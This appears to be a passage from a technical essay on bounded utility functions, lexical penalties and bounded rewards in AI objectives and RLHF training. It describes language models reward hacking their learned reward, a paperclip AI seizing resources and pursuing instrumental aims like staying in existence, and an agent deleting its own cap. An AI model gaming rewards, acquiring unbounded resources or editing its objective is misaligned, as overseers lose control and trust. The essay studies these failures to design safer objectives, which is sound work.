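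*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a version of the objection that applies even to Kosoy's function. Suppose another galaxy will contain n lives with probability p, whatever anyone here does. One option creates n lives here with a much smaller probability q, in a case where the other galaxy doesn't have its n lives. The other option creates a trillion times as many lives in the case where it does. With s = 10^10, n = 280 billion and q a trillionth of p, the first option is better under Kosoy's function, even though the second looks far better. The other galaxy's lives bring the world so close to the ceiling that all the new lives together can add at most exp(−28), or 7 × 10^−13, of the full range. The independence condition fails here, as it might in reality, since physical laws that allow huge populations in one galaxy probably allow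 them in others.

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* suggests that the objection matters less in practice because we usually add value a little at a time and can see the returns diminishing. He admits that an advanced AI might take one step large enough to reach the bound. Another reply is that most possible universes are far below the bound, so research into the past would hardly ever change a decision. That may be true of an enormous bound, but a modest one helps against muggers only because large populations come close to it. Even if the research is never worth doing, it still seems odd that the facts it would reveal are relevant.

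If a capped agent counts only what happens from now on, events in ancient Egypt no longer affect its choices, but its preferences become inconsistent over time. If its cap is 1,000 units and it expects to get 1,000 today, tomorrow's units add nothing to its total, so it will give them away. Tomorrow the count starts again, and it will give something up to get them back.

A deeper reply is that distant places are sometimes relevant. Kosonen gives an example that originates in Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). Earth and a distant planet each face a St Petersburg game giving 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and the same coin decides both prizes, so the planets always get equal numbers. In a second arrangement, one planet, chosen by another coin toss, gets a single life, and the other gets twice the original prize minus one. Each planet then has half a chance of 1 life, a quarter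 of 3, an eighth of 7 and so on, which is one life fewer than the original game gives at each probability. If each planet's prospects could always be judged separately, the second arrangement would be worse, even though both arrangements produce the same total number of lives however the coins land.

Nobody who cares only about the total can accept the principle in its most general form, whether or not their utility function is bounded. As Kosonen says, the counterexample doesn't rule out a version restricted to independent prospects, and Wilkinson defends his argument against Russell's objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Since the counterexample needs games with infinite expected value, it gives little reason to let facts about a few thousand ancient Egyptians determine a choice between finite numbers of lives.

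### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that some unattractive conclusion is unavoidable. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

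The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any payoff x for certain.
2. Unless the theory is timid, a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability, so there is a better ticket with a slightly lower chance.
3. Finitely many slight drops can bring the probability down to any positive number, however small.
4. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last ticket is better than x.

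The theory is then reckless, because for any sure payoff, it ranks an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite payoff higher. Every theory must therefore be timid, reckless or non-transitive. An agent that ranks acts by finite expected values is always transitive, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such an agent is timid exactly when its utility function has an upper bound. The objective n is reckless, and every bounded objective is timid, however high its bound.

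With n as the number of years, the devil gets very different results from three agents.

| Objective | Exchanges accepted | Final ticket |
|---|---|---|
| n | all 50,000 | 10^50,000 years, with probability 2 × 10^−22 |
| min(n, 10^100) | 100 | 10^100 years, with probability 0.90 |
| 1 − exp(−n/10^10) | 11 | 10^11 years, with probability 0.99 |

In this sequence, even an enormous cap makes a great difference, because the prizes reach it while the probability is still high. But suppose the devil offers only the first ticket and the last. The agent capped at 10^100 values the last ticket at about 2 × 10^78 years, so it trades its certain year for that ticket and almost certainly dies, just as the unbounded agent does. The agent with Kosoy's function keeps the year. So a timid theory can still recommend the exchange that makes recklessness look absurd.

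A modest bound has the opposite fault. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a fair coin toss gives either 10^10 happy years or an hour of misery. An alternative gamble raises the good outcome to 10^80 happy years and adds one second to the misery. An agent using Kosoy's function with s = 10^8 years refuses the alternative, because 10^10 happy years already bring its utility within 4 × 10^−44 of the upper bound, while an extra second of misery lowers it by about 3 × 10^−16 if a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good. The agent capped at 10^100 accepts the alternative.

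Modest bounds can also lead an agent to bet on improbable outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records describe a wonderful past, though a conspiracy may have forged them. Suppose the recorded past is worth 30s, with s = 10^10, and the chance of forgery is one in a million. The agent can choose an option that gives one unit each to ten billion people if the records are true, or one that gives one unit each to 1,000 people if they are false. It chooses the second, because if the records are true, the world is already so close to the bound that helping ten billion people adds almost nothing.

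Wilkinson would rather accept recklessness than these results. He argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor, citing research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about very large payoffs. But they also show that a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain, because some finite prize at the same odds would already have persuaded it and an infinite payoff is at least as good. Here the capped agent differs from the unbounded one, since it values the infinite payoff at N and won't give up one unit for a chance of it smaller than 1 in N.

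One might instead keep the objective unbounded but ignore small probabilities. An agent that disregards chances below 1 in 100,000 is safe from the mugger, whatever he promises. Beckstead and Thomas reply that it would still give up any sure payoff for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize. It would also consider a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one.

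## Writing bounds and large constants into AI objectives

A designer who wants an AI system never to break a rule can subtract a huge constant from its objective whenever it breaks the rule, or can give the rule lexical priority. With lexical priority, the system compares its options by their probability of breaking the rule and considers everything else only when those probabilities are equal.

Both versions need a test for whether a breach has happened, which in practice is probably the longest part of the description. The penalty version also needs the constant B, which takes about K(B) bits, while the lexical version needs only a short comparison rule instead. In Python, with b for the probability of a breach and v for the expected ordinary value, the penalty version is `v-10**100*b` and the lexical version is `(-b,v)`. The lexical version is shorter because Python already compares pairs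 by their first entries and breaks ties with the second. For a 333-bit B with no pattern, the lexical version saves roughly 300 bits.

But it returns two numbers, and no single real number can replace them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Suppose safe option X is better than safe option Y. Mixing X with any chance of the bad outcome makes it worse than Y, so no mixture is exactly as good as Y. This violates continuity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that infinite values also violate. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences meeting the other conditions still have expected utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers that the agent compares in order. Shakerinava and colleagues derive a version in which a safe outcome with ordinary utility u gets (0,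 u) and the bad outcome gets (−1, 0).

A simplicity prior over programs that return one number gives the lexical version no weight. Extending the prior to programs that return lists is easy, but it adds another choice about which programming language the prior uses.

### Three penalties, three choices

Suppose an AI runs a laboratory where each completed experiment is worth 1 and a breach would release a dangerous microbe. The AI can work fast, work carefully or leave the laboratory idle. Leaving it idle lowers the risk of a breach by only 10^−18 compared with working carefully, because an idle laboratory can still leak.

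| Plan | Experiments | Probability of a breach | Score, B = 10^9 | Score, B = 10^12 | Score, B = 10^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 2 × 10^−9 | 98 | −1,900 | −2 × 10^91 |
| Careful | 40 | 10^−9 | 39 | −960 | −10^91 |
| Idle | 0 | 10^−9 − 10^−18 | −1 | −1,000 | −10^91 + 10^82 |

The smallest penalty selects the fast plan, the middle one selects the careful plan, and the largest selects idleness. Lexical priority also selects idleness, and would do so even if the difference in risk were 10^−1,000. An agent that gives some probability to every computable world will rarely find two acts with exactly equal chances of a breach, so it would devote all its resources to tiny reductions in risk, and its ordinary goal would almost never matter. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexical objectives suit only cases where trade-offs are unacceptable, and that such cases may be uncommon.

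If the value of experiments has no cap, any finite penalty can be outweighed. Suppose the fast plan also has a 10^−30 chance of producing 10^200 experiments. This adds 10^170 to the plan's score, far more than the 10^91 by which the largest penalty favours the careful plan. If the ordinary part of the objective instead has a finite range R, and any two different breach probabilities differ by at least δ, then a penalty above R/δ leads to the same choices as lexical priority.

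*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate utility functions, for deference to humans, keeping its off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and its task. Large gaps between their finite weights put the functions in lexical order, and the task reward is bounded.

A designer can also avoid choosing B by setting a ceiling on the risk and maximising ordinary value within it. One method in *IR³* (2026), which tries to remove reward hacking from language models, automatically raises a penalty while measured hacking exceeds a ceiling and relaxes it once hacking falls below. But with a ceiling, the best policy may be to choose at random. If the laboratory's ceiling is 1.5 × 10^−9, the fast plan is too risky, but tossing a coin to choose between the fast and careful plans meets the limit exactly and averages 70 experiments, compared with 40 for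 the careful plan alone. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexical objectives don't need such randomising, provided the model has finitely many states and actions and discounts future rewards.

### A million paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a modest target can lead an AI to use resources without limit. Giving the AI such a target may therefore not be safer than attaching penalties to an ambitious one.

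Suppose a factory AI's objective is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is the probability that at least a million exist. After making them, the AI might have miscounted, and Bostrom points out that a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed". It can make success slightly more probable by recounting, installing better sensors, using more computers to check the data or making spare paperclips. The objective doesn't penalize any of these actions, so the AI prefers each of them to stopping. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom had already argued that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, serve almost any final goal.

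The cap limits how much the AI can still gain, but not the resources it will use to gain it. Even a small penalty for each action can therefore change its behaviour. Suppose the chance of failure is 1%, each recount cuts it to a tenth, and each recount carries a penalty of 10^−6. The fourth recount lowers the chance of failure from 10^−5 to 10^−6, a gain of 9 × 10^−6, which exceeds the penalty. The fifth would gain only 9 × 10^−7, which is less than the penalty, so the AI stops. If the designer had set the penalty a thousand times too low, the AI would make just three more recounts.

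A fixed penalty per unit of resources works less well with min(n, 10^100). If the penalty for a paperclip's resources is smaller than the paperclip's value, the AI keeps making paperclips for as long as it can, and if it is larger, the AI makes none. A penalty that grows with the square of the output would stop it somewhere in between, but the cap would then be irrelevant.

The penalty for using resources also has to cover whatever people want to protect. An AI penalized only for using electricity can still use up land. A penalty with no upper limit makes the objective unbounded below, so by de Blanc's theorem every untried act has an expected value of −∞ under a simplicity prior over worlds. Capping the penalty avoids this, but an AI that believes it has reached the cap can use more resources without further penalty.

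A deadline removes some of the incentive. If only paperclips that exist at midnight count, the AI gains nothing by recounting them afterwards, unless it is unsure whether midnight has passed. Before midnight, it still has a reason to use all the resources it can reach.

A satisficing rule accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99% chance of success. It doesn't require endless recounts, but it allows them, and it also allows covering the Earth with factories. The outcome depends on how the AI chooses among acceptable plans. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions an agent that picks one at random. If one in a hundred of the plans it might think of is ordinary and acceptable, and one in a billion is acceptable but involves seizing the world's resources, the agent will pick the second kind about one time in ten million. But if the threshold is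 so high that no ordinary plan meets it, every acceptable plan is extreme.

The designer must also consider whether the AI will keep its cap. Bostrom suggests that an agent has a reason to discard part of its utility function if storing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter. This could apply to a cap at 10^100, which never affects an ordinary choice. But wrongly acting on n in a case where the cap mattered could lose up to about 10^100 units by the agent's present objective, so saving resources worth one unit clearly justifies deleting the cap only if the chance of such a case is below about 1 in 10^100.

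### Bounded rewards in training

Engineers have bounded rewards for years, mostly to make training work. When DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games in 2013, it counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings could work for games with very different scoring. As a result, the rewards did not distinguish small gains from large ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a learned reward. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, calls the learned reward a surrogate for the utility that people care about. Reward hacking occurs when the language model finds responses with high scores but low utility,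 such as repetitive or very long ones.

These experiments test whether training is stable and how much harm reward errors do. They don't test simplicity priors, because they don't compare objectives by description length or measure which one a network would learn by default.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. The training method it studies uses another network, the critic, to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unreliable, which leads to erratic changes in the language model. The paper's own method, PAR, subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the model's response and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), to the difference. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 increases the reward from 0.5 to 0.73, while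 raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007.

They trained a model with two billion parameters and had another AI compare its responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives win rates adjusted for length on a standard benchmark.

| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | none | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation either side of its running mean | both, but they move | 0% |
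| Logarithm of a sigmoid | upper only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, perhaps because its ceiling rises with the running mean as the model learns to score higher. In a separate run, a fixed ceiling did help. It replaced the score r with min(r, 5), which has the form of a capped objective. A ceiling of 10^100 on the same scores would have changed nothing. Averaging the weights of several reward models also helped, giving a win rate of 60.7% with no bound on the reward.

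PAR also worked well on two of three other base models. Those two, with eight and nine billion parameters, had collapsed when trained on the raw score. The third hadn't, and PAR made less difference there. Fu and colleagues say PAR does little to improve the best version of a model that training produces. It mainly keeps the model good for longer, so engineers have more time to stop training.

The 2026 results also suggest that the position of a limit matters. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), rewarding a small model for obeying checkable instructions raised its compliance score from 22.2 to 41.4 but lowered its quality score from 3.98 to 2.16. A method called CALIF adds a bonus for responses whose likelihood under a reference model lies between a lower and an upper limit. With both limits, compliance rose to 28.8 and quality to 4.01.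 Quality was 3.51 without the upper limit and 2.16 without the lower one. A direct reward for likelihood reduced quality to 1.91 and more than tripled response length. This reward also had an upper limit, because likelihood can't exceed 1, but the limit was too high to be useful.

Other papers use bounds without comparing them with unbounded rewards. *RH-Detect* (2026) trains a model to estimate the probability p that a transcript contains reward hacking. The reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the transcript contains reward hacking and 0 otherwise, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Training was stable for all 588 steps. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) replaces a fixed limit on response length, which had made the reward drop suddenly, with a limit drawn at random between two lengths. The expected reward then falls linearly between those lengths,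 and performance improved faster as responses grew longer.

### Rare and enormous errors

Training from human feedback usually includes a second safeguard, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's responses have changed from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

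Suppose the original model scores above t with probability 1/t². Training can raise this probability to 100/t, which adds at least about 100 to the average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.0017 for t = 10^6 and about 0.0000024 for t = 10^9, so the model can gain 100 points while changing almost none of its responses. If the high scores come from errors in the reward, the responses are on average no better than before. With a light tail, such as a probability of e^−t, the same change gives a KL divergence of about 100 however large t is. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit.

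They looked for heavy tails in two reward models, using 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one test and 16,000 sequences from a chat model in another. Most results looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that one of the reward models would score highly. Using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They warn that future reward models may still have heavy-tailed errors, and that errors are probably not independent of utility in practice.

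In principle, a bounded reward prevents this failure. If every response scores between 0 and 1, changing one response in a million can add at most a millionth to the average. The bound must apply to each response, as it does in PAR. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding the average instead makes things worse. A few enormous scores can bring the bounded average close to its maximum, and the model then gains most by behaving like the original model on all other responses.

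A very high cap on scores gives almost no protection. If scores were capped at 10^100, the model in the example could still raise its average score by 100 points by reaching the cap with probability 10^−98, for a KL divergence of about 2 × 10^−96. Kwa and colleagues note that a language model's rewards are always bounded because it can produce only finitely many responses. They add that a reward can still behave as if it were heavy-tailed if its largest values are large enough.

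The KL penalty can have limits too. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses training that clips the quantity whose average is the KL divergence. It proves that this changes the training objective by at most the penalty's weight times the average amount clipped.

### Adding small terms to 10^100

A very large constant also causes trouble in ordinary computer arithmetic. The 64-bit floating-point format keeps 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Near 10^100, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2^280 (about 1.9 × 10^84) apart, so adding anything smaller than about half that gap leaves 10^100 unchanged. The order of operations can then change the result. Subtracting 10^100 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1, but adding 1 to 10^100 and then subtracting 10^100 gives 0.

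Suppose two plans for the laboratory both have a breach probability of 10^−9, but one completes 100 experiments and the other 40. With a penalty of 10^100, both scores round to −10^91, so the AI has no preference between them. Under lexical priority, it would choose the plan with more experiments. The ordinary goal affects the score only when the chance of a breach is below roughly 10^−84.

Rounding errors can also decide the choice. If the program calculates the same breach probability in two ways and the results differ in the last binary digit, the difference is about 2 × 10^−25. The penalty turns this into a score difference of 2 × 10^75, which outweighs any number of experiments. In the common 32-bit format, 10^100 becomes infinity, and comparing two plans by subtracting one infinite penalty from another gives NaN ("not a number").

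Rounding can cap an objective written without a bound, much as saturating arithmetic does. If a program adds 1 to a 32-bit floating-point total for each unit, the total stops increasing at 2^24, or 16,777,216, because the next whole number needs one more binary digit than the format stores and the sum rounds back down. In 64-bit floating point, the total stops at 2^53, about 9 × 10^15.

Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* presents a decision theory that deliberately ignores small terms beside infinitely larger ones. In his example, one lottery offers a holiday in Hawaii, and a second offers the same holiday plus a free magazine for anyone who doesn't win. Under expected utility theory, the second is better, but Lehmann thinks a rational person who cares only about the holiday could be indifferent. His theory gives up the independence condition, under which mixing two options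 with the same third outcome, at the same odds, never changes which is better. The laboratory AI also violates this condition, because it prefers 100 experiments to 40 when no breach is possible but is indifferent when both plans carry the same small risk of a breach.

A designer can prevent the large term from erasing the small one by using exact whole numbers and fractions, though these are slower and neural networks don't normally use them. Another way is to keep the breach probability and the ordinary value as two separate numbers, as lexical priority does.
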